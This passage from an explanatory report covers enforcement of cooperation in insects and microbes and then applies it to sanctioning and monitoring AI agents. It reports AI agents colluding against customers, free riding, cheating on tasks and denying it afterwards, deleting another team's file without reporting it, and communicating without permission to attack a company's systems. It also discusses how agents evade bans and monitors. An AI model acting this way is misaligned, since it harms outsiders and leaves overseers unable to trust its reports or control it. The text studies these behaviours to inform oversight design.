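But self-interest doesn't explain why the workers spared the queen's eggs, since relatedness gives them more reason to eat hers than each other's. The bees seem able to tell queen-laid eggs from worker-laid ones. When Zanette and her colleagues gave colonies wax egg cells from elsewhere, workers destroyed all 24 cells that other workers had both built and filled, compared with 50 of the 67 that a queen had built, filled or both. Workers might spare the queen's eggs because they indicate that she is productive. But she would have to produce 1.5 times as many males as the workers to make up for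 the difference in relatedness, and the workers were laying more eggs than she was.

The first social bees and wasps probably had queens that mated once, like these bumblebees. Zanette and her colleagues therefore suggest that policing began as rivalry between laying workers, and that relatedness helped maintain it later in species whose queens mate with many males. They don't know how it became the honeybee's version, in which nearly all the enforcers are workers that don't lay.

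### Corrupt enforcers

A corrupt enforcer punishes cheaters while cheating itself. The tree wasps that attacked egg-laying nestmates just after laying their own eggs are one example. Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modelled this behaviour in 2011 and called their model the corruption game. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) presents a slightly simplified version.

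In Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's simulations, individuals meet in pairs, and each always follows one of four strategies: it cooperates or cheats, and it either punishes cheaters or doesn't. Two cooperators get 2 points each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 4 points and the cooperator loses 1. A punisher loses h points when it punishes a cheater. The punished cheater loses L points if it is an ordinary cheater, or M if it is a corrupt enforcer, which cheats but also punishes other cheaters.

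If nobody punishes, cheaters take over. Corrupt enforcers can hold them back, because they pay for their punishing with what they take from cooperators. They can resist ordinary cheaters only when

L > M + h,

so they need a milder penalty than everyone else. If M + h is less than 1, being a corrupt enforcer pays better than cooperating even when everyone else is corrupt, and cooperators disappear. If M + h is more than 1, the two types coexist, and corrupt enforcers make up 2/(1 + M + h) of the population. With L = 8 and h = 0.2, the stable outcomes are as follows.

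| Penalty for a corrupt enforcer (M) | Corrupt enforcers | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | −0.5 |
| 1.8 | 67% | 33% | 0 |
| 4.8 | 33% | 67% | 1.0 |
| 7.7 | 22% | 78% | 1.3 |
| 8.0 | 0% | 0% (everyone cheats) | 0 |

Cooperation is most common when enforcers have only just enough privilege to make enforcement worthwhile. If M is very low, enforcers exploit everyone and then each other, and the population does worse than with no enforcement. If M equals L, enforcement isn't worthwhile and ordinary cheaters take over. A population of ordinary cheaters is stable in every row of the table, because a rare enforcer has no cooperators to exploit. The model is therefore better at explaining how corrupt enforcement can last than how it begins.

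Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin doubted that corruption helps human societies, where it tends to accompany more crime and less trust. Corruption also doesn't explain policing in the ant *Diacamma*, whose non-laying workers attack nestmates with developed ovaries. The researchers therefore changed the model so that cooperators make a tiny payment, such as higher status, to every punisher they meet. Their simulations used a payment of 0.01, one-twentieth of the cost of punishing.

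With this payment, a population of honest enforcers can be stable if the penalties for both kinds of cheater exceed 2, the extra amount a cheater gains by exploiting a cooperator. Everyone then gets 2 points, more than in any row of the table. When nearly everyone started out corrupt, up to 80% of simulations ended with honest enforcement. This happened most often when the two penalties were severe and equal. Punishing corrupt enforcers much more harshly than ordinary cheaters worked less well. Populations that started with almost no punishers never became honest.

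Honest enforcement can still break down if some cooperators stop contributing to it. When no cheaters are left, enforcers have nothing to do, and cooperators who don't contribute do as well as anyone else. These non-contributors can become common by chance, and once nobody contributes, honest enforcers lose their advantage. The blog post *paper value of hypocrisy* (2015) argues that because real police officers receive public wages, a society can recruit them by raising their pay instead of letting them cheat.

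Another danger is that cheaters will bribe the enforcers. In *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (2014), a central authority can prevent second-order free riding by punishing people who don't help to fund it, but it fails once cheaters can bribe it. Cooperation does better when the authority is weaker and citizens also punish some cheaters themselves.

The benefits of unequal power also depend on the game. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (2025) models individuals who meet repeatedly and can respond to their partner's past behavior. In that model, cooperation declines steadily as power becomes more unequal.

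### Punishment can stabilise harmful rules

A group can deal with second-order free riding by punishing both members who break a rule and members who fail to punish rule-breakers, but this would work for almost any rule. Boyd and Richerson (1992) made this point in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

Suppose following a rule lowers a member's payoff by k, punishing someone lowers it by h, and anyone who breaks the rule or refuses to punish a rule-breaker loses L. Once nearly everyone enforces the rule, members do better by following it when L > k and by punishing when L > h. Neither condition depends on the rule's effect on the group. For example, if a rule makes each member destroy 1 unit of food, with L = 3 and h = 0.5, a member who breaks it saves 1 unit and loses 3, and one who refuses to punish the rule-breaker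 saves 0.5 and loses 3. Because almost everyone obeys, enforcers seldom have to punish anyone, so even a wasteful rule takes little effort to enforce. Strong genetic links can preserve harmful traits for a similar reason.

Frank's policers, by contrast, suppress only behaviour that harms the group, so his model can't produce a harmful rule. In human societies, something else must determine which rules people enforce. One possibility is that groups with useful rules outcompete the others. *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* (Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki, 2017) proposes instead that rules reflect how much power different people have to enforce them. If so, a rule may last because it suits the enforcers, whether or not it helps the group.

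### Enforcement or relatedness?

Ågren and colleagues argue that enforcement is central to cooperation at every level of life, from genes in a genome to partnerships between species. Some of their best evidence comes from cases where enforcement was missing or arrived late. The P element is a piece of DNA that copies itself around the fruit fly genome and can leave flies sterile. Researchers first detected it in the 1970s, and American fly populations evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. *Wolbachia* bacteria, which pass from mother to offspring, kill male eggs in some insects. In one butterfly species, they reduced males to a few percent of the population. Then a gene that protects males spread within a few generations.

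Relatedness can't explain cooperation between a host and its bacteria. The bobtail squid keeps glowing bacteria in an organ that helps it hunt and hide. Each generation of squid picks up its bacteria from the sea, yet almost none of the bacteria cheat, because the squid has several ways to exclude or harm those that don't produce light.

The case for relatedness is stronger within species. Organisms that can live only as many-celled bodies have evolved only where the cells in each body are clones. A distinct worker caste in insects seems to have arisen only where queens mated with one male, which made the workers close relatives of the offspring they raised. Policing alone can't explain those origins. But relatedness is too low to explain why so few honeybee workers lay eggs today, as the models of worker reproduction showed. In insects, relatedness seems to have mattered most at the origin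 of the worker caste, and enforcement became more important after queens began to mate with many males.

Enforcement and relatedness also overlap as explanations. A precancerous cell that destroys itself leaves no descendants, so selection can favour its self-destruction only because it helps the body's other, nearly identical cells. Ågren and colleagues count this as enforcement, but it also depends on relatedness. They acknowledge that enforcement itself must evolve by benefiting either the enforcer or its relatives.

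Their definition makes the claim easier to support because it includes partner choice and the built-in links behind metabolic constraint, neither of which requires anyone to punish a cheater. But it excludes any action that did not evolve at least partly to reduce selfishness. If bumblebee workers eat eggs only to help their own sons, their policing is a by-product of competition, so the definition excludes it even though it has the same effect on other workers' eggs.

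Ågren and colleagues also recognise that their examples come from systems where biologists have looked for enforcement. They built six models to test the idea more broadly, ranging from early self-copying molecules to plants and pollinators. Enforcement evolved in all six over a wide range of conditions, though less readily when it reduced the enforcer's own fitness. But individuals in every model had some way to enforce cooperation, so the results can't show how often real organisms have one.

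## What has happened when AI agents were sanctioned or set to police one another?

Researchers have begun to test enforcement on AI agents run by language models. In some experiments, a computer program monitors the agents and fines them. In others, agents can spend tokens to punish each other. An agent can then save its tokens by leaving the punishing to others, a problem called second-order free riding.

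An agent can cheat other agents by keeping its own resources while sharing in what they contribute. It can also cheat on a task by breaking the rules to get a better result. Cheating on a task may harm only the person who set it, so it isn't always cheating in the biological sense.

### Fining firms that divide a market

In a Cournot game, firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had language models run two firms that could each make two products. The design came from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the number of units of it the two firms made together. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were swapped.

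If these firms compete, each should make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product and limits output to 60 units, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. This form of collusion, called market division, requires restraint because either firm could earn another 200 in a round by selling 20 units of its rival's product.

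Colluding firms therefore cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. The experiment tests whether penalties can break up harmful cooperation, which is a different problem from protecting cooperators against a cheater.

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but each model saw the prices, quantities and profits from up to 30 earlier rounds and kept notes. In 90 games there were no rules against collusion, and in another 90 the firms' instructions included a written ban.

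In the last 90 games, a program checked the market data each round for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list. The penalties started with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit. The program could also suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

The researchers scored each game from 0 (no collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depended on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than would happen under competition.

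| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings.

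However, the penalties did not deter firms from the start. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted in 81 of the 90 games. Every game still had at least mild collusion by the researchers' measure.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the detection rule but leave out wrongful penalties. In the example above, collusion adds 356 to a firm's profit and a 35% fine takes away 630, so the program must catch a colluding firm at least 56% of the time. With a 75% fine, catching it 26% of the time is enough. Fines on firms that did not collude would raise both figures.

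The drop in collusion is hard to interpret, because the program penalised firms for the same specialisation and market dominance that determined their scores. A firm could improve on those measures without making its customers better off. In Lin's experiment, firms often settled on about 80 units from one firm and 5 from its rival. At those quantities, the formula above gives a price of 57.5, lower than under competition, even though the market looks divided. Total profits were 16% lower with penalties than without rules, but the fines account for some of that.

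It's also unclear how much the fines mattered, because firms that faced them received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it, and no comparison group received the notices without the fines. The researchers did not test markets with three or more firms, firms that can talk to each other, or firms that try to exploit the program's fixed thresholds. The enforcer was a simple program with nothing to gain or lose, so the experiment does not show why an agent would enforce the rules.

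### Written rules and reliable records

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that a written rule can work very well. In the experiment, an agent handled a confidential file for one organisation. It could pass the work to a specialist inside the organisation or to a better one outside, but the outside specialist could not see the file without approval. Four models each played the agent in a range of situations, totalling 384 trials per condition.

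| Condition | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Program that checks a permission record the agent can change | 22 (5.7%) |
| Program that checks a permanent record | 0 |

The detailed rule and the permanent record both prevented every violation. Agents with the detailed rule never attempted one. Agents monitored through the permanent record attempted violations in 51 trials, and the program blocked them each time. In 44 of those trials, the agent then finished the job properly.

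The written ban in the Cournot game may have failed because it was harder to follow than Abdullah X's detailed rule. That rule described exactly what the agent must not do, and asking for approval earned almost as many points as breaking it (9 instead of 10). A firm told not to collude has less guidance, because even competing firms make more of their cheaper product and it isn't obvious when specialisation becomes collusion. In the worked example, the firm also has more to gain from breaking the rule, since collusion raises its profit by about 25%.

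DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations that got past the changeable record, while two of the other models committed none. Only one model acted in each trial, so the experiment tested whether an agent follows rules, not how agents treat each other.

Better records can also prevent false accusations. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining camp in which saboteurs weakened the supports at night and a fixed procedure later decided who or what had caused each collapse. In 107 verdicts on real sabotage, the procedure blamed an innocent party 44 times. The researchers then made the records keep the earlier reading whenever a warning sign changed, so that a sudden change led to a closer inspection. False accusations fell to 4, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75.

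The better records raised the chance of catching a cheater (p in the detection rule) and lowered the chance of penalising someone innocent (q). The experiment didn't use language models, so it doesn't show how AI agents would respond to more accurate enforcement.

### Free riders and punishers in 2025

Early experiments on shared resources left out punishment. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, agents had to limit how much they took from a common resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models consistently used it up.

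Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a public-goods game to test whether agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Each player chooses how many of its tokens to put into a shared pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally. The group does best if all players contribute, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens.

Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven shared one pot, a player got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Before contributing, the agents chose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away.

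The researchers compared standard language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows some of the results alongside figures from an earlier experiment on people.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
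| Llama-3.3-70B (standard) | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o (standard) | 13.7 | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Some reasoning models were frequent free riders. o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time, and its explanations show that it gave nothing because this maximised its own payoff. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed a steady, moderate amount at medium reasoning effort and always chose the group with sanctions.

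Every model rewarded others more often than it punished them, whereas people did the opposite. Rewards are less wasteful in this game because a reward moves a token between players, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. GPT-4o never punished anyone and earned the most, about 48 tokens a round. GPT-4o-mini, which punished once for every two rewards, contributed slightly more than GPT-4o but earned only about 41 tokens a round.

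But rewards may not deter a determined free rider. Most of the models that cooperated well rarely met one, because they were playing with copies of themselves. The researchers ran only five games with most models and one with o1-preview. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

### Whom agents punish

Several experiments in 2026 used a game closer to the classic one economists have tested on people. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put in a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. A player who contributes one token loses 0.6, but the group gains 0.6 overall. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but they keep contributing if they can punish each other.

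Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. At every size, final-round contributions were lower when punishment was available, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. In people, punishment raises contributions by about 12 tokens.

The agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more were punished more, while the largest model tended to punish those who contributed less. People in some societies also punish generous players, often in revenge for earlier punishment. Teo found no sign of revenge among the agents, since one that had just been punished was about as likely as any other to punish in the next round.

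Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models that anyone can download and run, most of them small. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by about half of a player's tokens. Most models punished readily, and contributions fell furthest in those that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

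*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports a third experiment, which used four models and many wordings of the instructions. In 268 games where agents could punish, the share of decisions to contribute something still fell from 89% in the first three rounds to 79% in the last three. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to contribute than others. About 52% of punishments hit players who had contributed at least the group average, which is similar to what random punishment would produce if about half the players had contributed that much.

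The researchers then told the agents that they were willing to spend credits to make a point. The number of punishments per game rose from about 7 to 22. Much of this punishment was badly aimed, and agents contributed slightly less often, but their average contribution rose by about 1.5 credits.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) found that punishment did keep contributions up. In one pair of games, agents that couldn't punish contributed 46% of their tokens in the first round and nothing in the last. When agents could punish, contributions rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, even though agents punished only at the start, which looks like deterrence. Agents used punishment in every repeat of the experiment, and final contributions were always higher than in games without it.

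The results probably differ partly because many models don't contribute less over time when punishment is impossible, as people tend to. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, only one of 11 models contributed less over time without punishment, and seven contributed more. Some ended close to the maximum, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions. The agents in *Bias Cascade* did stop contributing without punishment, which left room for punishment to raise contributions.

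This can't be the whole explanation, because Teo's agents contributed only 8 to 16 tokens by the end of the games without punishment, so their contributions had room to rise. But punishing generous players gives nobody a reason to contribute more. None of these games let agents report a free rider to an outside authority. Reporting might be more accurate, and it would not require each agent to pay to punish others.

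### How instructions change cooperation

In these games, instructions can matter more than punishment. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* reports that when agents were told that they choose the option that leaves them with the most credits, the share of decisions to contribute fell from 85% to about 6%, and punishment almost disappeared.

In a different cooperation game, Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which the instructions listed the two possible actions. This lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs were the same. A result from one model and one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in general.

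The same caution applies to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which reports that leading models easily break public promises to other players when it benefits them. Breaking such a promise clearly cheats other agents, but the instructions in these games told each player to maximise its own payout, and the agents may have treated that as their goal. In one game, players had five tokens each and the game multiplied the shared pot by 1.5. In a group of five, a player who broke a promise to contribute would gain 0.7 tokens for every token it held back.

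A cooperative goal doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents each requested part of a shared supply of 100 units of computing power. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 Mini to maximise the benefit to everyone instead of its own payoff, the group's efficiency in using the supply fell from 99.7% to 82.5%, because some agents asked for more than their own task needed on the grounds that the whole group needed it. Abdullah X noticed this pattern only after the main analysis, so it needs a separate test.

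Showing agents a limit can also lead them to ask for more. In the same experiment, the system capped every request at 30 units. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were trying to benefit everyone, 16 of 256 asked for exactly 30 when they could see the cap, compared with 2 of 256 when they couldn't. Instructing agents to request only what the task needed reduced this number to zero without any punishment.

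### Cheating on tasks

Other tests measure whether an agent cheats on the work itself. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates also differ within a company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. A rate of 0.8% reflects only a few cheating runs, so small differences among the models that cheated least may be due to chance.

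Cheating on a task can also harm others who share the same resources. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished the task without reporting the deletion.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the concern that such a model will also cheat when more is at stake. This is plausible, but testing a model on ordinary tasks can't show that it's true.

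The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller differences among the models it tested. The agents had to stay within set limits while searching a computer system for a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a run as cheating if the agent goes outside those limits or does something the rules forbid. The instructions did not encourage any model to cheat.

Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The difference between the two GPT models could be due to chance. When AISI asked the models afterwards, most did not admit to cheating. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

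AISI used a language model to monitor the others. The monitor read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions and marked any cheating it found. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, but it may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. If it missed one cheating run in five, for example, a measured rate of 12% would mean a true rate of 15%. The monitor did not penalise any agents, and it didn't have to give anything up to check them. Its results show that a model can help detect cheating, but not that agents would police each other if they had to give something up to do so.

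All of these tests took place in environments built by researchers. In July 2026, however, AI agents attacked the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The research organisation METR investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Like the colluding firms, the agents cooperated at the expense of outsiders.

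## Which of these mechanisms could work in institutions that oversee AI agents?

When a legume starves a nodule that fixes little nitrogen, the strain inside leaves fewer descendants and becomes rarer in the soil. A kind of AI agent, meaning a model version with its instructions and tools, instead becomes more common when people deploy it, copy it or train new models from it. Suspending one running copy therefore affects the rest of the population only if it changes what those people do.

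*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. If so, the balance between mutation and selection (x ≈ m/s) should apply to them too. As an invented example, suppose that updates and new instructions turn 1% of honest agents into cheaters each month (m = 0.01), and that people drop an extra 10% of the cheaters (s = 0.1). Cheaters then settle at about 10% of the population. If sanctions lead people to drop an extra 50%, the share falls to about 2%. Tests that catch half of these harmful changes before release would halve either figure. Overseers can therefore lower m as well as raise s, whereas a legume can only raise s.

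A penalty can also change a running agent's behaviour directly, as fines seemed to do in the Cournot market. But the effect ends with the run unless the agent keeps a record of the penalty or a developer uses such a record in training.

In plants and insects, enforcement worked best where cheating could be traced to the cheater, the enforcer controlled something the cheater needed, and enforcing benefited the enforcer. An institution for AI agents has to create all three conditions deliberately.

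### Platforms that cut off access

The closest counterpart to a legume is a platform that supplies agents with customers, tools, computing power or payment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) classifies the sanctions such a platform could use. The biological comparisons in the table are not from that paper.

| Type of sanction | What the platform does | Closest biological case |
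|---|---|---|
| Reward | Lowers the agent's reward or trust score, or rejects its output | A legume feeds a nodule less when it fixes less nitrogen |
| Capability | Removes tools, shared memory or ways to communicate | A soybean restricts a nodule's oxygen |
| Participation | Moves the agent to a restricted pool, suspends it or bans it | A fig tree drops a fig along with the wasp larvae inside |

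Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, and each lost reward when its price rose above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The programs learned from every round, so the penalty changed how they acted later. A language model that isn't learning can only respond to a penalty that is in its input. The rule would also penalise a firm that raised its price for an honest reason.

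It's harder to ensure that enforcement benefits the platform. A legume saves carbon when it cuts off a useless nodule, but a platform that takes a share of every sale loses income when it suspends a busy seller. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that collusion usually benefits the organisations whose agents collude, at consumers' expense. They therefore recommend that shared rules require every participant to monitor its agents. By analogy with the legume, we should expect platforms to act faster against agents that cheat the platform than against agents that cheat outsiders.

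How much an enforcer can control also depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation runs every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can switch off any of its agents. On the open internet, no one can force a stranger's agent to stop, though a business can refuse to deal with it.

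A platform can also withhold payment until someone has checked the work. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes a proposed standard, ERC-8183, that does this on the Ethereum blockchain. The client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or return it. Like a fig tree, the client doesn't have to identify a cheater in advance, but it has to trust the evaluator.

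Sanctions are harder to target at agents than at nodules. A plant can respond to one measurable product, nitrogen, whereas collusion can emerge from interactions among several agents without any of them planning it. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties may then fall on organisations that never instructed their agents to collude. Heavy penalties could also discourage useful cooperation. Idowu and colleagues propose these sanctions without testing them, so the classification shows what a platform could do but not how well it would work.

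### Agents that return under a new identity

A banned agent can often come back under a new identity, which a penalised nodule can't do because it is fixed to the root. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and redeploys it as a new agent.

Suppose a ban would deprive an agent of $1,000 in future business, but the agent can return under a new identity at a total cost of k = $20. The ban then costs the agent at most $20. Even if the platform catches every cheater and never makes a mistake, cheating is still profitable if it gains more than $20. If the platform catches only half of the cheaters, that threshold falls to $10. A longer ban doesn't raise the threshold, because the agent can return under a new identity instead of serving it.

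The true value of k includes more than a registration fee. Gatta and colleagues also count the cost of rebuilding enough of a reputation to attract business. In their model, an agent handles business worth v. It can do the work and earn a fee, which is a fraction f of v, or steal a fraction θ of v. If it steals, it loses a deposit, a fraction d of v, and must pay k to return. Leaving aside what it costs to do the work and to lock up the deposit, stealing earns more in that period when

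(θ − f − d)v > k.

With θ = 0.8, f = 0.05, no deposit and k = $100, an agent that handles $100 of business does better by staying honest. Once customers trust the same agent with $1,000, it can gain $650 more by stealing than by working. A deposit of more than 65% of the business it handles would remove that gain, but it would also burden honest agents, who couldn't use the money for anything else.

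The inequality leaves out the business an agent loses while it rebuilds its reputation, and that loss is another reason to be honest. But a better reputation brings an agent more money that it could steal. Gatta and colleagues find that, under some conditions, the temptation to cheat grows as an agent's reputation improves. A long record of good behaviour on small jobs is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will handle a large one.

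One way to raise k is to penalise the person or organisation responsible for an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend this, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. If a ban applied to the owner, starting again would require a new legal identity or a willing accomplice.

Payment networks already have some of what this requires. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase, so a bank could block the cardholder as well as the agent.

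Agents outside such networks are harder to identify. Proofs of personhood use biometrics or social connections to show that an account belongs to a unique human. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that these proofs don't carry over to agents, which people can duplicate at almost no cost, and suggests model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits instead. Even with registered identities, according to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an attacker can run a swarm of individually valid agents, an agent can switch to an altered model while running, and an owner can deny responsibility for what an agent did. Reid and colleagues add that in open environments, no authority has the standing to issue identities to everyone.

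Where k must stay low, a platform can limit the gain from cheating (g) instead. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes capping payments according to how much trust honest agents have extended to each part of a network. Fake identities in one part can't raise the total that honest agents risk there, however many an attacker creates. This resembles metabolic prudence in *Pseudomonas*, which also protects cooperators by leaving cheaters little to gain.

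### False ratings and wrongful penalties

When identities are easy to create, it is also easy to harm honest agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can list an agent and rate other people's agents. By May 2026, it had more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

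The registry's built-in summary averages the ratings and sets almost no limit on their size. If an agent has n ratings with an average of A, a single new rating of

(n + 1)T − nA

moves the average to any target T. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. The median cost of submitting a rating was between $0.0027 and $0.055. A rival can therefore raise the rate of wrongful penalties (q) for a few cents.

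Using the median instead of the average would stop a single extreme rating from deciding the score, but it wouldn't stop a crowd of fake reviewers from doing so. Xiong and colleagues traced who had first funded each reviewer's account and found signs of coordination among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated people may get their first funds from the same exchange. When the researchers removed the suspect ratings, 78% of rated agents on one blockchain and 87% on another had no ratings left.

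Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only from reviewers who can prove they dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or task. They also recommend limiting each owner's total influence, however many accounts the owner has. Both changes would make partner choice more reliable, because agents that choose partners by their records would be less likely to reward forgery.

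### Agents that monitor their own copies

Honeybee workers have less reason to police each other when they are more closely related. Copies of one AI model are more alike than any two sister bees, so they might let each other cheat.

Similarity alone doesn't justify that conclusion. A bee's leniency can evolve because her nephews carry her genes into the next generation. An AI model gets nothing comparable from another copy's success unless its training or instructions have given the copies a shared goal. Copies that share a goal have little reason to cheat each other, but they may cover for each other against outsiders. This is an inference from the theory of relatedness, not a finding about AI agents.

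Copies are also likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose each of two monitors catches 80% of cheaters and wrongly accuses 5% of honest agents, and either one's accusation leads to a penalty. If their errors are independent, together they catch 96% of cheaters and accuse about 10% of honest agents, so the gap p − q rises from 0.75 to 0.86. If they are copies that make identical errors, the second monitor adds nothing. An agent may also be able to predict what a copy of itself would miss.

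Different models should therefore monitor each other better, as long as they benefit from monitoring. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying agents a bounty for reports that an overseer confirms. This would address second-order free riding, but it could reward false accusations. Suppose making a report costs an agent 0.5 units, a confirmed report earns 10, and the overseer confirms 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones. A true report then earns 7.5 units on average and a false one earns 0.5, so agents would gain by accusing innocent ones. If an agent also loses 1 unit whenever the overseer rejects its report, a true report still earns 7.3 units on average, but a false one loses 0.4.

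In another of their proposals, the first colluding agent to confess would escape punishment, as the first company to report its own cartel can in many countries. This gives each agent a reason to confess before the others. But agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or punish the one that confessed. The overseer also needs evidence it can check, which an agent's account of its own reasoning may not provide.

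Separate monitors that don't compete with the agents they watch avoid some of these problems. Idowu and colleagues add that the team responsible for an agent's performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. Such monitors could still become corrupt, and if they are AI systems, the agents may learn to manipulate them.

### Breaking up harmful cooperation

Collusion is a form of cooperation, so an institution could fight it by creating the conditions that make cooperation difficult in biology. Cooperation among microbes tends to fail when unrelated microbes mix and groups are short-lived. Several of Idowu and colleagues' proposals would create similar conditions among agents, though they don't make the comparison. Platforms could regularly reshuffle which agents meet, introduce newcomers, use different underlying models, and delay information about what competitors have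 done. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which collusion between language models fell when there were more agents and the models were more varied.

They also suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form lasting partnerships. This conflicts with the need for stable identities, because an agent can't build a public reputation under a name that keeps changing. A platform could keep a permanent record of each agent and show other agents only a temporary name. Agents would then have to rely on the platform to tell them which partners had a good record, which would give the platform more power and increase the need for outside checks on it.

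### Access that depends on compliance

When a *Pseudomonas* cell loses LasR, it also loses the enzyme Nuh, without any other cell having to detect the change. An institution could try to create a similar link by making an agent's abilities depend on whether it follows the rules.

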